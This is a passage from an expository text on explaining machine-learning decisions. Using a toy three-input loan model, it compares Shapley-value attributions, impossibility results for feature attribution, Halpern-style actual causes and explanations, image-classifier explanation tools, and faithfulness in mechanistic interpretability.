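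Moraffah and colleagues group LIME with methods that consider only correlations and cannot estimate how altering a feature would change a prediction. This seems too harsh, because LIME alters inputs and reruns the model, so its data are the results of interventions. The problem lies in the weighted sum LIME fits to those results, which may summarise them badly.

Shapley values come from a 1953 solution to the problem of dividing the winnings of a game fairly among its players. SHAP, the best-known method that applies them to models, treats the inputs as players. It starts from the model's average output, reveals the inputs one at a time, credits each input with the resulting change in the expected output, and averages the credits over every possible order. For $M$ inputs, the score of input $i$ is

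$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_R \left[v(S^R \cup \{i\}) - v(S^R)\right],$$

where $R$ runs over the orders, $S^R$ is the set of inputs revealed before $i$, and $v(S)$ is the expected output when only the inputs in $S$ are known.

If the lender's applicants are spread evenly over the eight combinations, the average output is 0.5. Ben's output is 0, so his scores must add up to −0.5. They are +1/6 for income and −1/3 each for history and postcode. Income gets a positive score, even though losing it would not have changed his refusal, because it raises the average output when some of the other inputs are unknown. *Aumann-SHAP* (2026) notes that SHAP explains a prediction relative to a background population, not the effect of moving from one input to another.

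A related method, Integrated Gradients, compares the input $x$ with a single baseline $x'$, such as a black picture. It adds up the gradients along a straight line between the two:

$$(x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_j}\,d\alpha.$$

Karimi and colleagues studied four kinds of heat map, including this method and plain gradients, on 30,000 small image classifiers trained with different settings. The settings influenced the maps directly as well as through the predictions, and in the best-performing models the predictions had less influence on the maps. They conclude that the link between maps and predictions is far from ideal. But two networks can reach the same prediction for different reasons, in which case faithful maps should differ. The result shows that a prediction does not determine its map, but it does not show that the maps are unfaithful.

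### Credit for an input the model never reads

The Shapley formula does not specify how to compute the expected output when some inputs are unknown. Suppose a second lender's model, $f(H, P) = H$, uses only the repayment history. In this lender's records, $P$ always equals $H$, and half the applicants have $H = 1$. One applicant has a clean history and a listed postcode.

One option is to intervene, which means setting the known inputs to the applicant's values and drawing the unknown inputs from the whole population. The other is to condition on the data, which means drawing the unknown inputs only from people in the records who share the applicant's known values. The two options differ when only the postcode is known. Under intervention, the expected output stays at 0.5 because setting $P = 1$ provides no information about $H$. Under conditioning, the expected output is 1 because everyone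 in the records with $P = 1$ also has $H = 1$.

| Known inputs | Expected output by intervention | Expected output by conditioning |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $H$ only | 1 | 1 |
| $P$ only | 0.5 | 1 |
| $H$ and $P$ | 1 | 1 |

Revealing $H$ by intervention adds 0.5 whether it comes before or after $P$, and revealing $P$ adds nothing, so $H$ scores 0.5 and $P$ scores 0. When inputs are revealed by conditioning, whichever comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing. Each input then averages 0.25, so $P$ gets half the credit even though the model does not use it.

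This is essentially an example that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) give in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* to argue for intervention. They distinguish a person's true features from the numbers somebody feeds into the program. A hidden common cause may link a person's true history and postcode, but only the inputs cause the program's output, so one can calculate the effect of setting an input without knowing what causes clean histories. SHAP's inventors had defined the scores by conditioning, but approximated them by intervention because conditional expectations are hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues consider the approximation correct and the definition wrong, and they wrote the paper partly to stop others from trying to improve SHAP with better estimates of the conditional version.

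Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, reply that the right choice depends on what the scores are for, and that a refused applicant needs scores true to the model. To test this, they trained a model on LendingClub loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's inputs by Shapley score, and set up to ten of them to the population average in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the inputs were ranked by interventional scores. In a weighted sum, the interventional score is $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, the input's weight times its distance from the average. Setting the input to its average lowers the sum by exactly that amount, so the result was almost guaranteed.

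A biologist may care less about a particular model than about which genes affect the response to a drug. Chen and colleagues took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. They then trained a model designed to use few inputs, which tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional scores identified more of the 40 genes than interventional scores did, because they gave credit to correlated genes that the model didn't use. Chen and colleagues found that interventional scores also spread credit among correlated genes when the model was designed to share weight among them, so the biologist could choose that kind of model instead.

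Conditional scores can also help an auditor who suspects that a model is using permitted inputs as a stand-in for a forbidden one, although checking the correlations directly would reveal this too. They have a serious defect as explanations of a decision, because they use only the model's outputs for the kinds of people who have applied. If the second lender's model read only the postcode, the records and the conditional scores would be the same. Conditional scores for Ben also cannot distinguish the models of the two lenders in the previous section, which had identical records.

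A third option accounts for causal relations among the features. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) shows that the interventional scores above include an input's direct effects on the output but omit any effects through other inputs. If living at a listed postcode caused clean histories, a causal Shapley value would give $P$ some credit, but if a common cause produced both, the result would match the interventional one. Causal Shapley values suit an applicant who is planning to move, but they require causal knowledge about the world that Janzing and colleagues deliberately avoid needing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between intervention and conditioning as controversial.

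### Applicants who could not exist

The main objection to intervention is that it produces unrealistic inputs. Half the forms used to compute the interventional score for $H$ describe someone with a clean history and an unlisted postcode, and there is no such person in the records. Intervention can also produce a 20-year-old with 30 years in work, or a photograph with a grey square where the dog's head was.

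This does no harm for a model that copies $H$, since the rule settles what happens to such applicants. But a network that learned from these records was never trained on one, and its output for them may be an accident of training. Suppose it outputs 1 and 0 for the two kinds of people in the records, 0.3 for a clean history with an unlisted postcode, and 0 for a listed postcode without a clean history. Its output for every real applicant is the same as the simple model's, yet the scores for the applicant with both inputs change from 0.5 and 0 to 0.325 and 0.175.

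The new scores describe the network accurately, because it does respond to the postcode when the history is clean. Whether they help to explain a decision depends on the question. Predicting what would happen if an unusual form arrived requires knowing how the network behaves outside the records. But the network's reaction to impossible forms may obscure what has distinguished approvals from refusals so far. An interpretation should therefore state which alternatives it used.

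### What attributions cannot predict

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that for a large family of methods, a positive attribution score does not necessarily mean that increasing the input would increase the output, and a score of zero does not necessarily mean that the input doesn't matter. People commonly make both inferences. The paper cites a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

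The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores add up to the difference between the output and its average over a baseline population:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of functions that each take one input, every input gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

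The first assumption is that the input can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user cares about. The second is that the possible models include ones that behave in any given way inside the neighbourhood and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size satisfy the second assumption.

Now let a user try to decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near $x$, for instance that the output rises with income or that it falls. The user sees only the attribution. Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the first hypothesis, that the user correctly keeps it. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models that fit the second, that the user correctly switches to it. The theorem states that

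$$\text{specificity} \leq 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

A coin toss achieves 0.5 on both, and no way of using the attribution can guarantee a better trade-off.

The proof constructs models that behave differently near $x$ but receive the same attribution. For a one-input example, suppose an applicant's monthly income, in thousands, is 5 and the baseline person's is 1. For incomes between 4 and 6, model A's score equals the income and model B's score is 10 minus the income, so both give the applicant 5. Let both models give the baseline person 3. Completeness then requires the attribution for income to be 5 − 3 = 2 in both models, although a small raise would increase the applicant's score under A and decrease it under B. If A gave the baseline person 7 instead, the attribution would be −2, even though A's scores for incomes between 4 and 6 would not change.

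The attributions in this example correctly give the difference between the applicant's score and the baseline person's, but they don't give the effect of a small raise. The theorem rules out using attributions alone, without further knowledge of the model, to infer how the output would respond to nearby changes, but it does not show that SHAP's attributions are incorrect. It does not cover linear models, where common methods recover the behaviour exactly, or the loan model with its yes/no inputs. It also does not cover gradients, which Bilodeau and colleagues prove reliably detect sensitivity to small enough changes.

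Worst-case theorems can matter little in practice if the bad cases are rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also considered simple curves of the form $ax^n - x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution. For a suitable baseline, the sign of any complete and linear attribution at $x = 1$ does not match the direction of the curve between a quarter and a half of the time.

They also ran experiments on five standard tabular datasets and three image datasets, training ten networks on each. They moved one input at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded how the output responded. They then tested whether attributions could predict which direction was better to move an input in and which inputs the output was most sensitive to. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and a smoothed version of gradients sometimes did much better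 on tabular data, but no method clearly beat chance on images. The image test was hard because each input was a single pixel.

A relevant input can get a score of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives examples in which only one input is relevant to the prediction, yet that input's exact SHAP score is 0. The examples include regression models, so the problem is not confined to classifiers.

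*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) plays down the impossibility theorem, arguing that we shouldn't expect a sum of scores to capture a highly non-linear model. That is hard to reconcile with the curves above, or with a proof that needs only a function with a few straight pieces. The paper's own theorems identify a different limit. Separate scores fail even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, so the paper proposes scoring groups of inputs instead. This might also help with the loan model, where a clean history and a listed postcode are enough for approval together but neither is enough alone.

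Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then running the model on many altered inputs. In their example, a user wants to know whether a model responds to a ten-pixel watermark. If the model's output cannot change too abruptly, about 20,000 runs would detect a response more than 90 per cent of the time, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that vary together, so the method quickly becomes impractical for larger questions, although eight runs are enough to learn everything about the loan model.

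### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Changing entries on Ben's form shows how the model responds to each one, but not what Ben's efforts would do to the entries, or whether a clean history makes people more likely to repay. If he spends a year repairing his history, he may also lose his job or move house, and the form he submits next year will reflect all of it.

In *Linking Model Intervention to Causal Interpretation in Model Explanation*, Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a model that predicts drownings from ice-cream sales. Entering a higher sales figure raises the model's prediction, but selling more ice cream does not cause drownings. They prove that, under four conditions, a feature has a non-zero average effect on the model's output if and only if it is a direct cause of the outcome in the world. The data must include all the relevant variables, the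 statistical patterns in the data must match the causal structure exactly, the model must have learned the probabilities precisely, and none of its inputs may be an effect of the outcome. When some causes are unobserved, testing for a non-zero effect can still work if the data include a stand-in for each of them, but the test may then also pick out features that are not causes.

In *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, Nick Oh and Helen Jin argue that a reliable model and a faithful explanation of it are never enough to show how the world is structured. Researchers can check both without examining how the world produces the outcomes, so even perfect reliability and faithfulness would not be enough. In the pneumonia example, "the model predicts recovery because the patient has asthma" may correctly explain a prediction, but it would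 be a serious mistake to conclude that asthma protects people.

The theorem of Cheng and colleagues is compatible with this because its conditions supply the missing information. Neither a good test score nor a faithful attribution can show whether the data omit an important cause. Oh and Jin allow that an explanation may suggest a hypothesis about how something might work, if it also fits existing theory or scientists can test it independently. The ranking of leukaemia genes is useful in this modest sense, as a list of candidates for laboratory testing.

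### Explanations that do not cite causes

Karimi claims that all explainable AI is causal inquiry in disguise, and that the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for answering its questions. Those questions include what generates the data, how a model turns inputs into outputs, and why it made a given decision. He blames the field's disagreements on its failure to look for that causal model.

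The formal argument is weaker than it sounds. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model's predictions, so the causal model is, unsurprisingly, sufficient for such answers. Anyone who thinks that some good explanations are not causal will reject the definition. For a trained network, the complete causal model consists of all its weights and operations, which nobody can understand as a whole. Karimi recognises this and calls for research into grouping low-level steps into variables that people understand.

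Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, argues that some explanations in machine learning are mathematical, statistical or structural. One open question is why networks with far more adjustable parameters than training examples still do well on new data. This is a statistical regularity across many networks, and the explanation will probably come from statistical learning theory. Another question is why training tends to find good settings when it could get stuck in poor ones. Mathematicians have proved that training cannot get stuck in this way in certain very simple networks with some kinds of data. Other theorems show that networks can approximate any continuous function on a suitable range of inputs. Räz calls such results explanations of how something is possible, because real networks may not satisfy the theorems' assumptions and training may not find the approximation.

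These examples count against Karimi's claim about the whole field, but they concern classes of models, and Ben is asking about one decision. Structural facts can matter to a single decision too. The loan model treats Ben exactly like someone who has only a clean history, because its rule counts how many inputs are true and ignores which ones. This is a structural fact about the rule, not a cause of either refusal. Still, anyone who knows the rule can work out what would happen if any input changed, and Räz makes the same point about complete descriptions of any model. An account of Ben's refusal would not tell him why he was refused if it implied nothing about what would have changed the decision.

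Räz also warns against asking only which inputs would have changed the output. Asking only this means treating the model as fixed and looking for changes in the applicant, when it may be more appropriate to ask why the lender chose this model over another. For example, testing changes to Ben's form won't show why the lender keeps a list of postcodes.

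## Which inputs caused a particular decision

Ana's approval has no but-for cause, meaning a single input without which the output would have been different, with the other inputs unchanged. The computer scientist Joseph Halpern defined "actual cause" in a way that covers such cases and based a definition of explanation on it. *Explaining Image Classifiers* (Chockler and Halpern, 2024) applies both definitions to machine-learning models.

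### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

The definition needs a causal model $M$ and a context $u$. For the lender, $M$ consists of the three inputs, the output and the rule that connects them, and $u$ is whatever determines the entries on one applicant's form. The expression $(M,u) \models \varphi$ means that the statement $\varphi$ is true in that model and context, and $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x']\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true if somebody set $X$ to $x'$. $X$ can stand for one variable or several. In the modified version of a definition that Halpern first developed with Pearl, $X = x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if it meets three conditions:

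- AC1: $(M,u) \models X = x$ and $(M,u) \models \varphi$.
- AC2: There are other values $x'$ for $X$, and a (possibly empty) set $W$ of other variables with actual values $w$, such that $(M,u) \models [X \leftarrow x', W \leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
- AC3: No smaller part of $X$ meets AC2.

AC1 requires that the cause and the effect both occurred. AC2 is the but-for test, except that it allows holding some other variables at their actual values. AC3 excludes irrelevant factors from the cause.

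Changing one entry on a form does not alter the others, so $W$ can be empty and the addition in AC2 makes no difference to the loan model. If Ana's income and history are both set to 0, only her postcode is left and the model refuses. The same happens with any other pair, and no single change is enough. Changing all three would also lead to a refusal, but AC3 rules out the three inputs together as a cause because changing two is sufficient. Ana's approval therefore has three actual causes, each of them a pair of inputs.

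Ben's refusal depends on his history and on his postcode, so $H = 0$ and $P = 0$ are each a but-for cause and an actual cause. His income is not part of any actual cause, because changing it together with either his history or his postcode still leaves him with only one true input, and changing all three inputs is more than is necessary.

### From causes to explanations

An actual cause identifies what would have had to be different. Someone who asks why the model approved Ana may also want to know what was enough for approval. Halpern's definition of explanation combines the two, and it is relative to a set $K$ of contexts, which are the possibilities under consideration. $X = x$ is an explanation of $\varphi$ relative to $K$ if:

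- EX1: (a) In every context $u$ in $K$ where $X = x$ and $\varphi$ are both true, some part of $X = x$ belongs to an actual cause of $\varphi$; and (b) $(M,u') \models [X \leftarrow x]\,\varphi$ for every $u'$ in $K$.
- EX2: No smaller part of $X = x$ meets EX1.
- EX3: $(M,u) \models X = x \wedge \varphi$ for at least one $u$ in $K$.

The explanation must include something that helped to cause the output, guarantee the output across all the possibilities considered, contain nothing superfluous, and be possible. EX3 does not require the explanation to be true of any particular person, so an explanation of Ben's refusal must also match his form.

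Let $K$ contain all eight possible forms. Ana's income and clean history together guarantee approval whatever her postcode, but neither does alone. The same is true of the other two pairs of her entries, so her approval has three explanations. Ben's poor history and unlisted postcode together guarantee refusal whatever his income. They are the only minimal set of his entries that does so, so his refusal has one explanation with two parts.

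| | Ana (approved) | Ben (refused) |
|---|---|---|
| But-for causes | None | $H=0$; $P=0$ |
| Actual causes | $I=1 \wedge H=1$; $I=1 \wedge P=1$; $H=1 \wedge P=1$ | $H=0$; $P=0$ |
| Explanations, all eight forms possible | $I=1 \wedge H=1$; $I=1 \wedge P=1$; $H=1 \wedge P=1$ | $H=0 \wedge P=0$ |
| Explanations, own postcode treated as fixed | $I=1$; $H=1$ | $H=0$ |

Ana's causes and explanations are the same pairs only because of the two-out-of-three rule. Chockler and Halpern describe an election in which one vote out of three is enough to win. If all three people vote for the candidate, the only actual cause of the win is the three votes together, since all of them would have to change for the candidate to lose. But each vote is an explanation by itself, because it guarantees the win. They use this example to argue against a simplified definition by Mothilal and colleagues, which requires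 part of the explanation to be a complete actual cause in every context. Under that definition, the only explanation is that all three people voted for the candidate, which seems wrong because any one of their votes would have been enough.

Chockler and Halpern also prove that any minimal set of inputs that guarantees the output satisfies part (a) of EX1 if the inputs do not influence one another, every combination of them is possible, they alone determine the output, and some combination would change the output. For the loan model, it is therefore enough to look for minimal sufficient sets.

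### Explanations depend on the possibilities considered

In the last row of the table, $K$ contains only forms with the applicant's own postcode. With an unlisted postcode, a poor history guarantees refusal, so $H = 0$ explains Ben's refusal by itself. With a listed postcode, either an income or a clean history guarantees Ana's approval.

Both answers to Ben are correct, but they suit different purposes. If he cannot move house, the shorter one contains what he needs to know. But a lender that gives only the shorter answer treats Ben's address as fixed, and so leaves out the list of postcodes. Someone investigating the list would need the larger $K$. An explanation is therefore incomplete without a statement of which possibilities it covers.

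Restricting $K$ does not turn a correlation into an explanation. Suppose $K$ contains only forms on which history and postcode agree, as they did in the second lender's records in the previous section. The model refuses everyone in $K$ with a poor history, but $H = 0$ still fails EX1. Part (b) of EX1 sets the history to 0 in every context, including Ana's, and leaves the postcode unchanged. Ana's resulting form has an income and a listed postcode, so the model approves it.

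A guarantee in every context is often too strict a requirement, so Chockler and Halpern define partial explanations with a goodness $(\alpha, \beta)$. Here $\alpha$ is a lower limit on how often part (a) holds among cases where the explanation and the output are both true, and $\beta$ is a lower limit on the probability that setting $X$ to $x$ produces the output. Suppose that half of applicants have an income, one in ten has a listed postcode, and the two are unrelated. Relative to all eight forms, a poor history produces a refusal for everyone except the 5 per cent of applicants who have both. It is therefore a partial explanation of Ben's refusal with goodness $(1, 0.95)$.

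### Why, why not and why this rather than that

Researchers who apply formal logic to classifiers have almost the same notions under other names. Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. *A Unified Logical Framework for Explanations in Classifier Systems* (Liu and Lorini, 2021) illustrates the idea with a model that accepts loan applicants who have a job and either are male or own property. The model rejects a woman who has a job and rents a flat in the city centre. The abductive explanation is that she is not male and does not own property, because while both remain true, no change to her job or address could alter the decision. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of inputs whose change would alter the decision. Her gender is one such set, and by the same rule her lack of property is another.

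Liu and Lorini describe abductive explanations as answers to "why?" and contrastive ones as answers to "why not?". Every contrastive explanation must include at least one input from every abductive explanation. Otherwise, one could change the inputs in the contrastive explanation while keeping those in an abductive explanation fixed, and the output would both change and stay the same. Ben's only abductive explanation is the sufficient set $\{H, P\}$, so changing either input is enough to change his decision. Ana has three sufficient sets and no input is in all of them, so changing her decision requires changing two inputs.

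One can find a minimal sufficient set by starting with the whole form and trying to drop each input in turn. For Ana, dropping income first leaves history and postcode, both of which are needed, while dropping postcode first leaves income and history. If a program stops after one answer, the explanation it gives her depends on the order in which it checks the inputs. The procedure needs only one check per input, but each check must show that no values of the dropped inputs could change the output. This is easy for eight forms but can be extremely slow for a large network. Logic-based methods also need a symbolic description of the model, not just the ability to run it.

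Counterfactual explanations, which Wachter and colleagues introduced to explainable AI in 2017, describe a nearby input that would have received a different output. Ben's might be "if your history had been clean, the model would have approved your loan". An equally close alternative is "if your postcode had been listed, the model would have approved your loan". When an input is a number, such as income, the counterfactual includes the new value, whereas a contrastive explanation only names the input.

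A "why this rather than that?" question also specifies which alternative output matters. Suppose the lender starts offering a low interest rate to applicants with all three inputs and a standard rate to those with two, and still refuses everyone else. Ana gets the low rate. Each of her inputs is a but-for cause of her getting it rather than the standard rate, since losing any one would move her to the standard rate. But if she asks why she got the low rate rather than a refusal, the answer is again a pair of inputs. To adapt AC2 to such questions, one replaces $\neg\varphi$, which allows any other output, with the particular output in the question.

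### Which explanations can guide action

Unlike editing one entry on a form, changing one thing in a person's life often changes others. *Causal Explanations and XAI* (Beckers, 2022) examines which explanations remain good guides to action when this happens. In its example, a bank grants a loan if the applicant's income plus five times their savings exceeds 225,000. Savings equal 30 per cent of income plus an initial deposit, and people with savings of more than 1,000,000 rent a safety deposit box. Everyone with a box therefore gets a loan, but renting one would not help anyone get it.

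A sufficient explanation gives conditions that guarantee an output. Savings of 45,001 guarantee a loan at any income. An income of 50,000 and a deposit of 25,000 also lead to a loan, because they produce savings of 40,000. But an applicant told that this income and deposit are enough might spend 20,000 of the savings, and the bank would then refuse the loan. Beckers would avoid this misunderstanding by having the explanation state which variables nobody may interfere with, in this case savings.

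A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have produced a different output. For example, an unsuccessful applicant with an income of 75,000 and savings of 25,000 might need an income of just over 100,000 if their savings stayed the same. Just over 85,000 would be enough if their savings rose with income, as savings normally do. The lower figure is better advice only for someone who will let their savings grow, so an explanation that gives it must also mention savings.

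Often no short counterfactual explanation exists. Beckers imagines an applicant with an income of 250,000 and a deposit of 50,000, who would get the loan at any income. He still counts the income of 250,000, rather than 200,000, as an actual cause of the approval, because only the higher income guarantees the loan without the deposit. This matters to someone who is considering both taking a lower-paid job and spending their deposit. For Beckers, a value is an actual cause if it is part of a minimal sufficient explanation that the alternative value would not have improved. The last condition excludes, for example, a fire that sets off sprinklers that put it out. The fire and the working sprinklers together ensure that the building doesn't burn down, but having no fire would ensure this without relying on the sprinklers, so the fire is not an actual cause of the building's survival.

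Beckers proves that many of these distinctions disappear if no input influences another. The different kinds of sufficiency become equivalent, as do the different kinds of counterfactual dependence, and every part of a minimal sufficient set is an actual cause. On this definition, each of Ana's three inputs is a cause by itself, whereas on Halpern's the causes are pairs of inputs. Both definitions pick out the same inputs and differ mostly in how they group them.

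Ben, who plans to apply again, needs a counterfactual explanation. If Ana is thinking of moving, she needs a sufficient explanation, which will show her that she can live anywhere as long as she keeps her income and clean history. If the lender gave her the equally correct explanation that cites income and postcode, she might turn down a house for no reason. To advise applicants about real changes, the lender also needs a causal model of their lives. Beckers assumes perfect knowledge of that model, which a lender is unlikely to have.

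### Degrees of responsibility

Halpern's definition either counts something as a cause or does not. In 2004, Chockler and Halpern proposed a graded measure called the degree of responsibility. An input's responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other inputs that would have to change before it became decisive. Each of Ana's inputs has a responsibility of 1/2, because one other input would have to change first. Ben's history and postcode each have a responsibility of 1, and his income has 0, although its Shapley value was positive.

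In *Evaluation of Black-Box XAI Approaches for Predictors of Values of Boolean Formulae*, Armoni-Friedmann, Chockler and Kelly (2025) give a method for calculating responsibility exactly when a true/false rule mentions each input only once. The method takes time proportional to the length of the rule. For other rules, including the loan model's, they use an exhaustive search that takes exponential time.

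They then compared attribution tools with the exact answers on randomly generated rules. On rules where making an input true could push the output either way, their own tool, B-ReX, identified the most responsible inputs in 34 to 78 per cent of cases, depending on the setting, while Shapley values did so in 15 to 40 per cent. Part of this difference arises because the test measured responsibility, which B-ReX is designed to estimate and Shapley values are not.

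### Explaining real image classifications

Image classifiers have far too many inputs for an exhaustive search. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, therefore use a simpler definition in their tool ReX. An explanation is a minimal set of pixels that produces the original label when a preset value masks all the others. This covers only one way of filling in the rest of the picture, whereas EX1 covers every context in $K$. They report that requiring the same label whatever the other pixels show gives much less intuitive results. Even with the simpler definition, deciding whether a set of pixels is an explanation is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

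ReX finds an approximate answer. It divides the picture at random into four rectangles, runs the classifier with different combinations of them masked, and subdivides the ones that matter. It repeats this from 20 random starting divisions and averages the results to rank pixels by responsibility. It then starts from a fully masked picture and restores pixels in that order until the classifier gives the original label again. The resulting set of pixels is sufficient but may not be minimal.

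The researchers tested ReX on three classifiers and four image collections. The average explanation covered 3.0 to 4.3 per cent of the image for ResNet50, 2.9 to 3.6 per cent for ConvNext, and 14 to 22 per cent for ViT, which uses the transformer design also found in language models. Each explanation took about six seconds. When the researchers restored pixels in the order given by other tools, they usually needed more pixels. For ResNet50 on the ImageNet collection, the average was 6.5 per cent with LIME's ranking and 67 per cent with a common estimate of Shapley values, compared with 3.3 per cent for ReX.

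A small explanation contains little irrelevant material, but its pixels may not be the ones a person would choose. In one collection, 64 per cent of the pixels in ReX's explanations for ResNet50 lay inside outlines that people had drawn around the objects. Chockler and colleagues treat this overlap as a sign of quality. But a classifier may rely on the background, like the one that recognised wolves by the snow, and a faithful explanation of its output would then lie outside the outline.

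Most pictures, like Ana's form, have several explanations. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2023) presents MultEX, a tool that finds explanations that do not overlap. Out of 3,923 ImageNet pictures classified by ResNet50, it found only one explanation for 333 and at least two for the others. When each explanation had to reach 90 per cent of the classifier's original confidence, the number of pictures with only one explanation rose to 2,052. Many of the extra explanations therefore produce the right label with less confidence than the full picture.

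ResNet50 labels a picture of a tennis player "tennis racket". MultEX found two explanations that include parts of the racket and a third that consists of part of the player's shorts. The shorts produced the label with slightly higher confidence (0.25) than the other two (about 0.23). A tool that gave only one explanation could easily have missed the shorts. They are sufficient for the label on a masked background, but this does not show that ResNet50 would have labelled the full picture differently without them, since the racket was also there.

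No tool can list every explanation for every picture, because a picture with $n$ pixels can have as many as $\binom{n}{\lfloor n/2 \rfloor}$ explanations, a number that grows exponentially with $n$. Ana's approval has three explanations, the maximum for three inputs.

### Explaining why something is absent

Masking works badly for negative outputs. Suppose masking an entry on a loan form sets it to 0. The model refuses a completely masked form, so by ReX's definition the explanation of Ben's refusal is the empty set. If masking set entries to 1 instead, the explanation would again be his history and postcode. The same problem arises when a brain scan classifier outputs "no tumour", because the classifier may well give a blank picture the same label.

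Chockler and Halpern argue that Halpern's definition can handle outputs such as "no tumour" without changes. Under that definition, an explanation is a set of pixels whose values make "no tumour" very likely. At least one of those pixels must also belong to a minimal set of pixels that would produce "tumour" if their values changed. A radiologist does something similar when pointing to the most suspicious regions and saying why none of them contains a tumour.

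Tumours are rare, so almost every scan with a certain grey pixel in one corner is clear, and that pixel can score highly as a partial explanation. To prevent this, Chockler and Halpern calculate the probabilities from scans of patients whose doctors suspect a tumour, and require $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to be very close to 1. The explanation then has to include pixels from all the likely tumour sites. If doctors know how small a tumour can be, a simpler explanation is a net of healthy pixels with gaps too small to contain a tumour.

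Chockler and Halpern wrote in 2024 that no existing tool for image classifiers could explain an absence, such as the finding that a brain scan shows no tumour. The tools start by ranking pixels by importance, but a tumour could appear anywhere in the brain, so no pixel matters more than the others to that finding. Chockler and Halpern proposed a way to explain absences but did not test it on scans.

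### When the route to the output matters

All these calculations treat the model as a direct link from inputs to output. Liu and Lorini point out that many difficult questions about causation don't arise for such a simple system, because it has no intermediate steps. A neural network does have intermediate steps, which make the set $W$ in AC2 important.

*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty et al., 2026) describes a bank that rejects all women and checks the credit only of men. A woman with bad credit applies, and the bank rejects her. Neither her gender nor her credit is a but-for cause, because the bank would also have rejected a man with her credit or a woman with good credit. But the bank never looked at her credit, so her gender must have caused the rejection. AC2 gives the same answer. She did not in fact fail a credit check, and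 if we hold that fixed and change her gender, the bank grants the loan. Changing her credit would not change the decision, whatever facts we held fixed.

Beckers describes a firm that hires a candidate only if neither Billy nor Cindy objects. Billy objects to everyone who is religious, and Cindy objects to everyone who is not. Every candidate is therefore rejected, and the outcome does not depend on religion or any other input. Yet for a religious candidate, religion is an actual cause of the rejection if we hold fixed that Cindy did not object. Identifying this cause matters for judging whether the firm is fair, though it gives the candidate no way to get the job.

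Finding out which variables to hold fixed takes a lot of computation, because the number of possible sets doubles with each additional variable. In tests by Urbaniak and colleagues with a 60-minute limit, an exact search for actual causes ran out of time at 17 variables. Their alternative method samples sets of variables to change and to hold fixed, then averages the effects into a score. They prove that, under certain conditions, the score is positive exactly when the candidate is an actual cause under Halpern's definition. Within the same time limit, the method handled between about 73 and 145 variables, and it identified causes correctly 85 per cent of the time with up to 89 variables. They have also applied it to a working property-valuation model trained on millions of data points. Sampling may miss a cause that shows up only when a rare combination of variables is held fixed, and the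 method needs a causal model that includes the intermediate steps.

A table of inputs and outputs does not contain those steps. The bank in the example lends only to men with good credit. A second bank could have the same record by checking everyone's credit first and considering gender only for those who pass. It would also reject the woman with bad credit, but there her credit would be the actual cause. At both banks, the table supports two minimal sufficient explanations, her gender and her credit, and we can't decide between them without knowing the order of each bank's checks.

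## The steps inside the model between input and output

An observer at each bank could answer the question by watching which check the clerks did first. A neural network also works in steps, and its owner can record all of them, but the records are unlabelled numbers.

Suppose the lender runs its rule on a two-stage network. The first stage adds income and history and stores the sum, $I + H$. The second adds the postcode and approves the loan if the total is at least 2. A consultant who has seen only the forms and the decisions believes that the network stores $H + P$ and then adds the income. His account gives the right output for all eight forms. It also implies the same Shapley values, but-for causes and sufficient sets of inputs as the true account, because these depend only on which output each form receives. Knowing exactly which inputs caused Ben's refusal is therefore not enough to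 tell how the network combined them.

The consultant's mistake would matter if a regulator banned the use of postcodes. An engineer who believed him would look for the postcode in the first stage, mistake the second-stage input for income and leave it alone, so the postcode would still affect decisions. In a network this small, the engineer could find the mistake by reading the wiring. In a large one, each unit typically receives numbers from a whole layer, so the wiring rules out very few accounts of how the network reaches its decision.

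### Matching the outputs and matching the steps

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An interpretation is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its steps also match the model's internal mechanisms. In the paper's definition, an explanation $E$ is explanatorily faithful to a model $M$ over a data distribution $D$ to the extent that, for inputs from $D$, the activations $s_i$ that $E$ gives for each layer $i$ closely match the activations $x_i$ that $M$ computes.

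The consultant's account is perfectly faithful in behaviour, but it gets the stored value wrong for half the forms. For Ben, the network stores 1 and the account gives 0. These values match only when income and postcode have the same value. If income and postcode had the same value for everyone who ever applied, the account would be explanatorily faithful over the lender's data, but still wrong about other forms.

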